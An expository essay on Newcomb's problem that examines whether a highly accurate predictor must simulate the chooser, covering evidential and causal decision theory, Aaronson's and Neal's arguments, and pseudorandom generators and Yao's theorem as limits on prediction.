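# Must a reliable predictor of an agent simulate that agent?

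## Newcomb's problem and three meanings of "simulate"

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose well when the outcome is uncertain. Someone predicts what a person will choose, sets the prizes according to that prediction, and then lets the person choose. The predictor might get the choice right just by knowing what people of the same age and schooling usually do, or by understanding the person's reasons well. Some writers think neither is enough for reliable prediction, which they believe requires simulating the person. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "reliable" and "simulate" mean.

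### The boxes and the payoffs

The American physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960 but never published it, according to *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010). Benford had worked with Newcomb. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969. In the usual version, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor, which may be a person or a thing, has already forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that you would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that you would take both. You know these rules and that the predictor is reliable, but you don't know the forecast.

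| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking only the opaque box is that people who do so almost always find $1 million in it, while people who take both boxes almost always leave with $1,000. The argument for taking both is that the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and in either column of the table, taking both pays $1,000 more.

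In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Martin Gardner gave his *Scientific American* column to Nozick, who had read readers' letters about an earlier column on the problem. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take only the opaque box, 37 would take both, and five recommended cheating. The other 17 rejected the set-up, 13 because they thought its conditions were impossible or inconsistent and four because they thought that assuming such a predictor leads to a contradiction.

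Nozick suggested that the predictor might be a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of our brains and is checking a theory of human psychology, or, if the reader preferred, God. The problem specifies what the predictor achieves but not how, and it doesn't mention a simulation.

### Where the two decision theories part

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected outcome when the act itself is treated as evidence. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. Sjölander (2026) explains in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that EDT ranks an act by the average utility among agents who actually perform it, while CDT ranks it by the average utility that would follow if something outside the agents made them perform it. The two rankings agree for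 most everyday decisions, but they can differ when an act, such as taking one box, is a sign of something good that it does nothing to cause. Sjölander observes that decades of debate have produced no consensus on which theory is right.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works out how good the predictor has to be before the theories disagree. Write R for the predictor's accuracy, the probability that the forecast matches the choice. Assume that R is the same for people who take one box and for people who take both, and count each dollar as one unit of utility. EDT then gives these values:

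- one box: R × 1,000,000
- both boxes: R × 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,001,000, which comes to 1,001,000 − R × 1,000,000

Taking one box has the higher expected value when R × 2,000,000 exceeds 1,001,000, that is, when R is above 0.5005. At an accuracy of 0.9, the expected value is 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both.

For CDT, let p be your probability that the million is in the box. Your choice cannot change p, because the predictor has already finished. Taking one box is worth p × 1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × 1,000,000 + 1,000. Taking both is therefore worth 1,000 more whatever p is, and R does not enter the comparison. So the theories conflict for every accuracy above 0.5005. This threshold depends on the prizes, and would be 0.55 if the large prize were only ten times the small one.

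A predictor hardly better than a coin is therefore enough to make the two theories conflict. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6, but Neal thinks many people would still take one. Other philosophers commonly use figures of 0.9 or 0.95, and according to Wolpert and Benford, Newcomb did not insist on a perfect predictor. The puzzle about choice can arise even with a predictor so crude that nobody would think it simulates anything. Anyone who argues that prediction requires simulation must have a much more accurate predictor in mind, and should specify how accurate.

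### Accuracy for whom, and over which choices

An accuracy of 0.9 may be an average over people, or it may hold for each person, so that the prediction about you has a 0.9 chance of being right given everything you know about yourself. The EDT calculation needs the figure for you. As Neal notes, you might accept that the predictor is right about 90 per cent of people and still suspect that you have some unusual trait, shared by fewer than a tenth of them, that makes the record irrelevant to you. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to Gardner's column, had made a related complaint that one-boxers compare the average payoffs of people who took one box and people who took two, when they should compare the payoffs open to a given individual.

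These figures differ in Neal's case of an "impersonal" predictor, which makes the same forecast for everybody, based on whichever choice is more common in the population. If 80 per cent of people would take one box, the predictor puts a million in every opaque box. It is then right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer, so it is right about 80 per cent of people overall without having examined any of them.

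Yet a chooser in this situation may reasonably put the probability that the predictor is right about her at 0.8, whichever choice she makes. Suppose she knows that 80 per cent of people make the same choice but not which choice it is, thinks the two possibilities equally likely, and considers herself typical. If she finds herself taking one box, the probability that one-boxers are the majority becomes (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), which is 0.8. The same calculation applies if she takes both. She can reach this figure even though the predictor knows nothing about her beyond the population she belongs to. The figure would be evidence of the predictor's knowledge of her only if it stayed high after she learned more about herself and about the method.

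Predictors also differ in how many of an agent's choices they can predict. Your neighbour may know that you will take both boxes, because you have been saying so for years, but have no idea what number you would pick between one and a hundred. Forecasting one choice is a much smaller task than forecasting every choice an agent might make, including those it would have made in a different mood or while recalling a different memory.

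Leslie (1991) describes a predictor with the more impressive kind of range. The chooser has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, deciding at the last moment and often "as randomly as I could", and the predictor, Professor Laplace, has been right every time. Tossing coins would have less than one chance in 10<sup>6,020</sup> of matching that record. An equally long record spread over twenty thousand people, one choice each, might be far less remarkable. If those people had settled opinions about the boxes, a predictor could achieve it by asking each of them one good question.

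Wolpert and Benford cite a proof that any given prediction algorithm must fail on at least one prediction task. But that task need not be predicting which boxes the agent takes, so the proof doesn't rule out a predictor who is always right about that choice.

### What would count as a simulation

A person divides 9,184 by 7 on paper, using long division. She works through the digits from left to right, gets remainders of 2, 0, 1 and 0, and arrives at 1,312. A pocket calculator gives the same answer. Has the calculator simulated her?

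The calculator has simulated her in the weakest sense, an *output match*, which means that the predictor gives the same answers as the agent. The match holds for this sum and every other sum she gets right. It fails when she forgets to bring down a digit, because the calculator then shows the correct answer and she writes the wrong one. An output match with a fallible reasoner has to include the mistakes, so being good at arithmetic is not enough to predict someone who does it badly.

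A *structural simulation* is a process whose successive states map, in order, onto the relevant states of the agent. Whether the calculator qualifies depends on how its circuits do the division. If it subtracts sevens column by column and stores what is left, its memory holds 2, 0, 1 and 0 in turn, which match the remainders on her sheet of paper. A calculator that instead multiplies 9,184 by a stored approximation to one-seventh and rounds the result displays the same answer without ever holding those remainders.

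The strongest sense is a *conscious copy*, a structural simulation that also has the agent's experiences. If the person doing the division is bored, or pleased when the last remainder is zero, a conscious copy would be too. Hardly anyone would attribute such feelings to a pocket calculator, even one that stores all the remainders.

Prediction may imply simulation in one of these senses but not in another. In the weakest sense the implication is trivial, because a predictor who is always right about which boxes the agent takes matches the agent's output for that choice by definition. The structural claim needs an argument about how predictors could work. Neal makes a claim of this kind when he contends that nearly perfect prediction is feasible only if the predictor simulates the chooser's thoughts.

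Neal argues from this structural claim to a conscious copy using functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role among the causes and effects in a mind. If functionalism is true, the simulated chooser is conscious, and you could not tell whether you were the simulation or the original. A reader who rejects functionalism can accept the structural claim without concluding that the simulated chooser is conscious. Showing that a predictor gives the right answers doesn't establish either the structural claim or functionalism, and the argument for a conscious copy needs both.

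### Hidden numbers

Much of the dispute concerns agents whose choices come from a *deterministic process*, in which the current state and the rules for how it changes together determine the next state. An agent's *internal state* is everything inside the agent that may affect its choice, such as memories, moods and numbers it has in mind.

Neal gives a simple example of how a small piece of internal state can decide a choice. You resolve to take one box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number, and both boxes otherwise. Until you add them, you don't know what you will choose, so the choice feels random to you. But the phone number was in your memory before the predictor started, so a predictor who knew your plan and your number could work out your choice by adding the digits.

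A predictor's accuracy is limited when agents choose by a random process whose outcome nobody can foresee. Suppose half of all agents take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that sorts the two groups perfectly will be right 80 per cent of the time and can do no better. Nozick excluded such cases by adding a rule that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it predicts that you will rely on a random event.

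A chooser could follow a deterministic rule that gives the predictor a harder task than adding up the digits of a phone number. She could start with a secret number, such as 1234, and square it to get 01522756. She keeps the middle four digits, 5227, and repeats the process to get 3215, then 3362, and so on. Each time she faces the boxes, she moves to the next number and takes one box if it is even. The starting number is called the *seed*, and anyone who knows the seed and the rule can compute all her later choices.

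A sequence is *pseudorandom* relative to given limits on time and information if a deterministic rule produces it but no predictor within those limits can distinguish it from coin flips. A person might be baffled by a sequence generated by squaring four-digit numbers, but a computer can try all ten thousand seeds almost instantly, and cryptographers have much stronger rules.

Determinism also does not guarantee that anyone could make the forecast, even in principle. Nozick remarked in Gardner's column that scientific laws might determine events without being recursive, in which case no algorithm could compute those events from the laws.

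The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has argued that a choice could depend on any memory, so a reliable predictor would have to capture everything about you. In a related argument, the choice depends on a pseudorandom calculation, which the predictor would have to carry out. Some go further and claim that the predictor must retrace the agent's computation step by step. Others reply that regularities in people's outward behaviour are enough for reliable prediction. Another reply is that the predictor may have a shortcut that computes the result of a process in far fewer steps than the process takes. Still others conclude that no such predictor is possible. Seventeen of Gardner's readers reached the same conclusion for their own reasons.

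## The argument from internal state

In a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson imagines a chooser who resents the predictor. It reminds her of Andrew, a counsellor at Camp Kirkville who once lectured her for hiding candy bars under her bed. To see whether the predictor can follow her thoughts, she counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville" (13), "Andrew" (6) and "candy bar" (8). The total, 27, is odd, so she takes one box.

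A predictor that knew nothing about the camp would have had to guess. She could just as easily have used some other memory, so Aaronson concludes that anyone who can reliably predict her choice should be able to predict anything else about her. He calls predicting her choice "you-complete". The term comes from the theory of computation, where a problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a method for solving it would be enough to solve all the others. He infers that the predictor must be running a simulation so detailed that it is a copy of the chooser, and he uses this to justify taking one box.

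Aaronson has repeated the argument with other memories. In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, the chooser counts the letters in the name of her first-grade teacher, and Aaronson argues that the predictor needs to know everything about her because nobody can say in advance which aspects of her will matter. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) uses the name of an obscure childhood friend. Its conclusion is more tentative, saying only that it "seems to me" that the predictor must have a copy of the chooser, whereas in 2005 Aaronson said that the predictor had to be running one "by definition".

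### Neal's brain measurements and Lewis's replicas

The statistician Radford Neal thought of the idea independently, and says the philosophy journal *Mind* rejected a paper he wrote on it in the 1980s. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, starts from the common feeling that our will draws on our whole being, so that any of our memories might affect what we do. He accepts that many actions are easy to predict, but thinks the choice between one box and two must be hard to predict for at least some people. He sees no plausible way to predict it accurately except by measuring the relevant aspects of the person's brain and simulating her mental processes on a very powerful computer.

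Neal adds that anyone who wants us to take the paradox seriously should at least hint at how a predictor could be so accurate without simulation or causes that work backwards in time. That is a reasonable challenge, but not having found a good alternative doesn't prove that none exists. In his August 2026 paper, Neal himself describes an alternative for less accurate predictors. He argues that statistics about categories of people could make predictions accurate enough for the two decision theories to conflict. He now says that simulation seems necessary only for very high accuracy, such as 0.9999.

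Neal's reason is that statistics on past choices help only up to a point. A predictor can improve its forecasts by recording more about each person, perhaps down to the strengths of individual synapses. But the more it records, the less each person resembles anyone whose choice it has already seen. It can then learn little from past choices about how these details will affect the next person's choice, so it needs to understand how her brain works. Neal also points out that her choice might depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind while she is deliberating, or whether her pencil lead breaks during a calculation. The simulation would therefore have to include the room she is sitting in.

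The philosopher David Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) appears to offer early support for the argument, because it calls simulation the predictive process "par excellence". Lewis says that one way to predict whether he will take the thousand dollars is to make a replica of him, put it in a replica of his situation and see what it does. The replica might be an atom-for-atom copy, a working scale model at 1:148, a pattern of bits in a computer or some beads on an abacus.

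Lewis doesn't argue that prediction requires simulation. He sets aside other predictive processes, "if such there be", because his subject is the prisoner's dilemma. In that problem, two people who cannot communicate each do better by betraying the other, though both would be better off if neither did. Lewis wants to show that this is a Newcomb problem in which each prisoner serves as a replica of the other. A fellow prisoner may be a very poor replica, but Lewis says the match only has to be slightly better than chance. This is a much looser kind of simulation than a copy of someone's brain. Even his more reliable replicas only have to match him "in the respects relevant to my decision", which leaves open how many respects those are.

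### The argument as a reduction

Aaronson says that they could include any memory or feeling you care to use. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. You can make your choice depend on any fact about your internal state.
2. Nobody can say beforehand which fact you will use.
3. A reliable predictor must therefore be right whichever fact you use.
4. For any yes-or-no fact about your internal state, there is a rule that ties your choice to it. If you follow that rule, a correct forecast of your choice reveals the fact.
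5. The predictor therefore has, or can work out, every fact about your internal state.
6. Anything that can do this is, or contains, a copy of you.

The first five steps amount to a *reduction*, which in computer science means turning one problem into another so that a solution to the second also solves the first. Suppose someone wants to know whether your first teacher's name had an odd number of letters. They could ask you to take one box if it did and both boxes if it didn't, then look at the forecast. If the predictor is right, a forecast of one box means the number was odd. By repeating this with other rules, they could find out everything about your internal state, one yes-or-no question at a time.

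In the comments under his post, Aaronson compares this to the halting problem, the task of determining whether a computer program will ever stop. Anyone who could solve it could also tell whether a program will ever reach a particular state, by altering the program so that it stops if and only if it reaches that state. The letter-counting rule similarly makes a chooser's choice of boxes reveal the answer to an unrelated question.

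However, the reduction works only if the predictor remains accurate when the rule changes. If it can only predict what you will actually choose today, its prediction gives us one fact about you, which may have nothing to do with your teacher. The argument therefore depends mostly on step 3.

The predictor may also need to simulate more than the chooser's internal state, since her choice could depend on a friend's advice or the number of birds she counts outside the window. When a commenter raised the influence of the environment, Aaronson was willing to consider a predictor that simulates the environment too. Neal makes the simulation more manageable by having the chooser deliberate in a room isolated from the outside world.

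### Three bits of memory

To see how much a predictor needs to know, suppose the only facts about the chooser are whether each of her three camp phrases has an odd number of letters, recorded as 1 for odd and 0 for even. "Camp Kirkville" gives 1, while "Andrew" and "candy bar" both give 0, so her internal state is 100.

Three bits can form eight states, from 000 to 111. A rule for choosing assigns either one box or both boxes to each state, so there are 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, possible rules.

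A predictor that knows which rule she will use needs only one bit, the rule's answer. If she has decided to take one box when the counsellor's name is odd, the predictor can ignore the camp and the candy bars. Even if her rule uses all three phrases, the predictor might learn the answer by overhearing her mutter "twenty-seven".

A predictor that has to be right under all 256 rules needs all three bits. For each bit, one of the rules tells her to take one box exactly when that bit is 1, so correct forecasts under those three rules would reveal her state. Three bits are also enough, since anyone who has them can apply any of the rules.

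In Aaronson's story, the agent follows a *parity* rule and takes one box if the number of 1s is odd. Suppose the predictor knows about the camp and the candy bars but not the counsellor's name, which is equally likely to have an odd or even number of letters. "Andrew" brings the total to 27 letters, so she takes one box, whereas "Simon" would have brought it to 26 and she would have taken both. The predictor knows two of the three bits but is right only 50 per cent of the time, no better than if it knew nothing.

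Under most rules, not knowing one bit reduces the predictor's accuracy less. Suppose she instead takes one box if at least two of the bits are 1, and all three bits are random. Half the time, the two bits the predictor knows are the same, which determines her choice. Otherwise it has to guess, so its accuracy is 75 per cent.

That is also the predictor's average accuracy over all 256 rules, if it knows which rule she is using. The missing bit makes no difference under 16 of the rules, so the predictor is always right when she uses one of them. It does no better than chance under another 16, including parity. The letter-counting stories all use parity, so they make it look as if any missing fact would ruin the forecast. Whether it would depends on how people choose.

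### From "could" to "does"

In the first comment under the 2005 post, a reader called Wolfgang questioned whether predicting someone's behaviour requires emulating her completely. He later added that the predictor need only forecast which boxes she will take, not her inner feelings, and that this might involve only a small part of her brain. Aaronson replied that she could base her decision on any feelings or memories she liked, so anyone who can predict the decision should be able to predict the rest.

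A predictor can be reliable without being ready for everything the agent could do. Suppose a woman has ordered soup for lunch every weekday for ten years. A waiter who forecasts soup is a reliable predictor of her lunch. She could choose tomorrow's lunch by counting the letters in her first teacher's name, and the waiter, who has never heard of the teacher, could then be wrong. But he has good reason to think she won't choose that way.

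Newcomb's chooser differs from someone ordering soup in that she knows about the predictor and may want to test it, but she also wants the money. Neal observes that participants typically have no reason to randomize, because the usual arguments lead them to prefer either one box or both. Choosing by counting the letters in a camp counsellor's name is much like randomizing in this respect. EDT recommends one box and CDT recommends both, so neither gives her a reason to count letters. If she is going to follow one of these arguments, the predictor may only need to know which.

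Wolfgang similarly argued that if Aaronson's own solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a person knew and accepted it. He repeated the point when *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* appeared, and Aaronson answered in the comments by sketching a game. If everyone became a one-boxer, predictors might get lazy and put the million in every box. Taking both boxes would then pay, so some people would do it, and the predictors would have to start paying attention again. Aaronson expected the proportion of two-boxers to settle at an equilibrium.

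In this game each predictor receives a single bit, sometimes wrong, indicating whether a chooser is a one-boxer or a two-boxer. The predictor doesn't have to simulate the chooser to get it. Aaronson was deliberately describing imperfect predictors, so the game doesn't contradict his claim about predictors that are never wrong, but it does mean the claim has to be about high accuracy. He seems to accept this elsewhere too. When a student suggested that a limited dataset would be enough to predict people very well most of the time, Aaronson said this was probably true, and mentioned a simple program of his that correctly guessed which of two keys people would press next about 70 per cent of the time.

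The argument's force depends on how accurate the predictor must be. Suppose it is right about everyone except the letter-counters, whose choices it gets right half the time. If letter-counters make up a share *s* of all choosers, its average accuracy is 1 − *s*/2. It can reach 0.9 even if one chooser in five counts letters, but it can reach 0.9999, Neal's figure, only if no more than one in 5,000 does. The argument that this higher accuracy requires simulation therefore works only if more than one chooser in 5,000 is this hard to predict, which doesn't follow from the fact that anyone could count letters.

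The argument is stronger if the predictor has to be accurate for each person. A chooser who has just decided to count letters knows something unusual about herself. However good the predictor's average is, she can't reasonably expect it to be right about her with probability 0.9999 unless she thinks it can predict people who count letters. Neal made a related point in 2006. If errors occur because a careless assistant sometimes fills the wrong box, they don't depend on what any chooser is thinking, so nobody has grounds to consider herself an exception. If the predictor tends to fail when someone thinks of one particular argument, a person who has thought of it may be able to beat the game.

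Another commenter, Cheshire Cat, doubted that people can base a choice on just any aspect of their experience, since human minds have limited computing power. This seems right, because an agent can't count the letters in a name she has forgotten, or take one box if a particular neuron fired twice in the last second. The reduction can therefore extract only facts that she can call to mind and use, which leaves out a good deal about her.

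Neal's examples avoid this difficulty, because nobody has to decide to let a memory surface or a pencil lead break. It is also more plausible that people's choices sometimes depend on such things than that many people count letters. But an accidental influence can't support the reduction in the same way. If the thought of an old friend happens to lead someone to take one box, a predictor may need to foresee that thought. It doesn't follow that we could use the same predictor to find out how many letters are in her teacher's name, because her choice doesn't depend on that fact. So accidental influences are a reason to think that the predictor needs detailed knowledge of some people's minds, but not that the task is you-complete.

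Aaronson narrowed his claim after Cheshire Cat pressed him. He now held that, to predict your choice of boxes, the predictor needs to foresee only the things in you or around you that could affect that choice, but must still create another instance of you, at least at the moment when you choose. Cheshire Cat accepted this, on the understanding that the predictor should know whether you will have quark spaetzle for dinner but not necessarily whether you will end up with an odd or even number of research papers.

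On this version of the claim, how much the predictor must know varies from person to person. Someone who made up her mind about Newcomb's problem years ago might take both boxes regardless of her mood or what she happened to remember. Since little would change her choice, the predictor needs to know very little about her. It would need to know far more about someone who changes her mind every few minutes.

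### Defining a copy

As part of his answer to Wolfgang, Aaronson defined a complete emulation of you as anything that can predict your behaviour, much as the 2005 post defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. He admits that this seems circular, but compares it to arithmetic, where a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication.

The 2013 essay gives more of a defence. Suppose two entities both respond to every situation exactly as you would. Aaronson asks what right we would have to call one the real you and the other a mere model, when no behavioural test could tell them apart. If we have no such right, we can infer from perfect prediction that a copy of you exists, without knowing how the predictor works or having a theory of consciousness.

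Wolfgang's objection still applies under this definition. The definition concerns something that can predict your behaviour in general, but Newcomb's predictor only has to forecast one choice. Aaronson needs the reduction to get from that one choice to the rest of your behaviour. If the predictor is right about you only because you were never going to count letters, it may be very bad at predicting anything else you do, and the definition then gives no reason to call it a copy of you.

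Even if the predictor can forecast everything you do, the definition assumes a lot in calling it a copy of you. Someone holding a card with "100" written on it could forecast the three-bit chooser's choice under all 256 rules. By the definition, the card and its reader together are a copy of her. This may not matter much when there is so little to copy. For a human, though, Aaronson needs a complete output match to guarantee a conscious copy, because he wants you to wonder whether you are the one inside the predictor.

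Functionalism, which Neal relies on, doesn't by itself guarantee that a predictor with the right outputs has your experiences. It ties mental states to their roles inside a mind, so a functionalist could deny that the predictor has your experiences if its internal workings are very different from yours. A functionalist who denies this can accept the first five steps of the argument and reject the sixth.

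A student at the lecture raised another objection, that anything able to simulate one person can presumably simulate someone else, and by the definition would then be both of them. Aaronson replied that the simulation has to bring a copy of you into being but isn't identical to you, and could bring many other things into being too. In that case, he said, the predictor's problem is "you-hard" rather than "you-complete". In the theory of computation, a hard problem is at least as difficult as every problem in a class and may be more difficult than any of them.

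This correction is sensible, but it makes the definition somewhat less simple. If the predictor merely contains a copy of you, it makes sense to ask which part is the copy. One can't tell from its forecasts, and would have to look at how the machine produces them.

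## The argument from pseudorandomness

Anyone who knows the names and phrases that Aaronson's chooser counts can forecast her choice by counting their letters. A more careful chooser could do a calculation on what she remembers and choose by the result. Neal's rule of adding up the digits of a phone number is a simple example, but a phone number isn't very secret, and the sum takes only a few seconds.

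A stronger rule uses a *cryptographic hash function*, a public procedure that turns text of any length into a fixed-length string of bits. Its designers try to make it impractical to recover the text from the string, and a tiny change in the text scrambles the whole string. Suppose the first word anyone said to her at Camp Kirkville was "hello". She applies SHA-256, a standard hash function with a 256-bit output, to that word and takes one box if the last bit is 0 and both if it is 1. The last bit for "hello" is 0, so she takes one box, but capitalizing the word as "Hello" changes the last bit to 1 and she takes both.

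Someone could know that the digits of her phone number have an odd sum without knowing the number, but nobody knows a comparable way to get the last bit of a hash without the exact text. So the predictor needs the memory exactly as she will write it down, including any misspelling.

The hash doesn't make her choice hard to predict if the memory is easy to guess, though. Suppose the predictor thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she will use "hello". It can hash the word, forecast one box and be right at least 60 per cent of the time. If there were a million equally likely memories, about half the hashes would end in 0, and forecasting the more common outcome would typically be right about 50.04 per cent of the time.

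### Pseudorandom generators

The computer scientists Blum and Micali (1984), in *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits*, describe four ways to bet on a coin toss. You will win half the time if you bet before the toss, and also if you bet while the coin is in the air, even though its motion already determines how it will land. A pocket calculator won't help, because the coin will land before you can enter anything. But they suspect you might win 51 per cent of the time with a powerful computer that photographs the coin and calculates its speed and momentum. They conclude that how random an event is depends on the computing resources of whoever is trying to predict it.

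In *Pseudorandom Generators*, Goldreich (2008) contrasts this with two older theories of randomness. In Claude Shannon's information theory, perfect randomness means that every outcome is equally likely, and no deterministic rule can stretch a short random string into a longer one that is perfectly random. In the theory that Andrey Kolmogorov and others developed, a string is random if no program much shorter than the string can produce it. A million choices computed from a short seed would not be random under either theory, but they can be random in the newer sense if nobody with limited computing power can tell them from coin flips.

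A *pseudorandom generator* is a deterministic program that produces such strings. Let the seed have *k* bits, chosen at random, and let the generator *G* turn it into *m* bits, with *m* greater than *k*. A test *D* is any efficient procedure that reads *m* bits and answers 1 or 0. *G* is a pseudorandom generator if, for every such test and every positive polynomial *p*, the following holds once *k* is large enough:

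|Pr[*D*(*G*(seed)) = 1] − Pr[*D*(coin flips) = 1]| < 1/*p*(*k*)

The left-hand side is the difference between how often the test answers 1 on generated strings and how often it does so on real coin flips. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in *k*, such as *k*<sup>3</sup>, whereas trying every seed takes about 2<sup>*k*</sup> attempts. The generator must be efficient too, but a test may run for much longer than the generator does. This makes the idea useful to a chooser who wants to be unpredictable, because she can produce her choices with less work than her opponents can put in.

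*Next-bit unpredictability* is closer to the predictor's problem in Newcomb's case. The predictor *A* knows the generator and has seen the first *i* bits, but doesn't have the seed. The sequence is unpredictable if, for every efficient *A*, every position *i* and every positive polynomial *p*, the following holds once *k* is large enough:

Pr[*A*(*b*<sub>1</sub>, …, *b*<sub>*i*</sub>) = *b*<sub>*i*+1</sub>] < 1/2 + 1/*p*(*k*)

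If each bit encodes one of her choices of boxes, no efficient predictor can use her past choices to predict the next one noticeably better than chance.

*Pseudorandom Numbers* (Lagarias 1992) describes a generator based on the RSA cipher. A toy version multiplies the primes 3 and 11 to get 33. It then cubes a seed of 7 to get 343 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 13. Repeating this with 13 leaves 19, and the next two remainders are 28 and 7. A chooser who takes one box when the remainder is even and both when it is odd would take both boxes twice, then one box, then both. Because 33 is so small, the sequence soon repeats, and anyone can try all the seeds. With two secret primes of several hundred digits each, nobody knows an efficient way to predict whether the next remainder will be odd or even.

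A sequence of numbers can look irregular and still be predictable. A popular older method generates each number by multiplying the previous one by a constant, adding a second constant, and taking the remainder after dividing by a third. With well-chosen constants the numbers seem well mixed, but Blum and Micali cite a proof that an observer can work out the sequence without being told any of the three constants. Goldreich also warns that a generator may pass every statistical test anyone has tried and fail the next one.

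### Yao's theorem

The output of a pseudorandom generator must pass every efficient test for randomness, while next-bit unpredictability requires only that no efficient predictor do noticeably better than chance at guessing the next bit from the earlier ones. A theorem credited to the computer scientist Andrew Yao shows that the two conditions are equivalent.

Blum and Micali attribute the theorem to a 1982 paper by Yao. Reyzin writes in the cryptography lecture notes *Pseudorandom Generators* that the theorem isn't in that paper, where Yao still wondered whether Blum and Micali's generator would pass every test. As Reyzin understands it, Yao later found a proof but never published it.

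One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If a predictor can guess some bit of a generated string correctly 51 per cent of the time, we can turn it into a test that outputs 1 when the guess is right. The test outputs 1 51 per cent of the time on generated strings but only 50 per cent of the time on coin flips, so it distinguishes the two.

The other half starts with a test *T* that can distinguish generated strings from coin flips and uses it to build a predictor. Suppose *T* answers 1 more often on generated strings, by a margin of ε. The proof, which Reyzin sets out in full, goes like this:

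1. Make a series of hybrid strings. Hybrid *i* takes its first *i* bits from the generator and the rest from coin flips, so hybrid 0 is all coin flips and hybrid *m* is all generated.
2. Let *t*<sub>*i*</sub> be the probability that *T* answers 1 on hybrid *i*. From hybrid 0 to hybrid *m* this probability rises by ε in *m* steps, so at least one step, say from *j* to *j* + 1, raises it by ε/*m* or more.
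3. To predict bit *j* + 1, take the first *j* generated bits, add a random guess *g* for the next one, fill in the rest with coin flips and run *T*. If *T* answers 1, predict *g*. Otherwise predict the opposite.
4. Let *a* be the probability that *T* answers 1 when *g* is right, and *c* the probability that it does so when *g* is wrong. The predictor is right with probability *a*/2 + (1 − *c*)/2, or 1/2 + (*a* − *c*)/2.
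5. When *g* is right, the string is just like hybrid *j* + 1, so *t*<sub>*j*+1</sub> = *a*. In hybrid *j* that bit is a coin flip and matches the generated bit half the time, so *t*<sub>*j*</sub> = (*a* + *c*)/2. The difference between them is (*a* − *c*)/2, which is exactly how much the predictor beats chance by.

The predictor therefore succeeds with probability at least 1/2 + ε/*m*. If a test has a margin of 0.1 on strings of 1,000 bits, the resulting predictor will be right at least 50.01 per cent of the time on one of those bits. That is too small an advantage to make the predictor reliable, but it still counts as beating chance in the theorem, because *m* is only polynomial in *k*, so dividing ε by *m* leaves a non-negligible advantage.

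### What nobody has proved

A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to reverse for typical inputs. Cubing a number and taking the remainder after dividing by the product of two large primes seems to be an example. Goldreich states the theorem that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Lagarias notes that proving secure generators exist would be at least as hard as settling whether P equals NP, the best-known open question in computer science. That question is, roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. He also describes an "unpredictability paradox": if a deterministic function is unpredictable, it is difficult to prove anything about it, including that it is unpredictable.

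Blum and Micali proved a conditional result about a generator they built from the discrete logarithm problem, which is to recover an exponent from the remainder it produces. They showed that any efficient method of predicting the generator's next bit better than chance would give an efficient way to solve that problem. If a chooser used their generator, an efficient method of reliably predicting her from her past choices alone would be a major mathematical discovery.

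If one-way functions don't exist, every efficient generator is breakable. If a chooser computed a long run of choices from a short seed, some efficient predictor would then have a noticeable advantage at some point in the run. The advantage might be small, but she could no longer rely on an efficient calculation to keep her choices indistinguishable from coin flips.

### Is pseudorandomness the only escape?

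Pseudorandomness may be the only way for a deterministic agent to escape prediction that takes little computation, depending on what we count as an escape. We consider only deterministic agents because physical randomness would be another way.

If escaping prediction means that no efficient predictor ever does noticeably better than chance, even after seeing all the agent's earlier choices, the claim nearly follows from Yao's theorem. Such an agent's choices pass the next-bit test, so no efficient test can distinguish them from coin flips.

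It only nearly follows because the theorem concerns sequences, and a pseudorandom sequence needn't come from a pseudorandom generator.

An agent who once tossed a coin a hundred times and memorized the results could use them, in order, for her next hundred choices. She is now deterministic, and nobody without the list can predict her choices better than chance, but she isn't expanding a short seed into a longer sequence. Another agent might use far more computation on each choice than the predictor has available. As Lagarias points out, Yao's theorem puts no limit on the resources needed to produce the sequence.

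The theorem also describes what happens as seeds get longer, but a particular person has a memory of fixed size. The lecture notes *Pseudo-Random Number Generators* give a version with an explicit time limit and margin of error, which is easier to apply to a single agent. This version can rule out a predictor that has an hour without ruling out one that has a century.

If escape only means that the predictor is sometimes wrong, the claim is false. Suppose a chooser computes two pseudorandom bits each time and takes both boxes only if both bits are 1. A predictor that always forecasts one box is right 75 per cent of the time, and no efficient predictor without the seed can do noticeably better. Her choices aren't pseudorandom, since anyone can distinguish them from fair coin flips by counting how often she takes one box, but the predictor is still wrong a quarter of the time.

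Someone defending the claim could reply that this chooser still has pseudorandom bits inside her. But a predictor can also be wrong about someone who uses none, for example because her choice depends on her phone number and the predictor doesn't know it. Some functions are hard to reverse for only some inputs. If a chooser announced the output of such a function and let one bit of the input decide her choice, a predictor might recover the input nine times out of ten and guess her choice the rest of the time. It would then be right 95 per cent of the time, which is easily enough for EDT and CDT to disagree.

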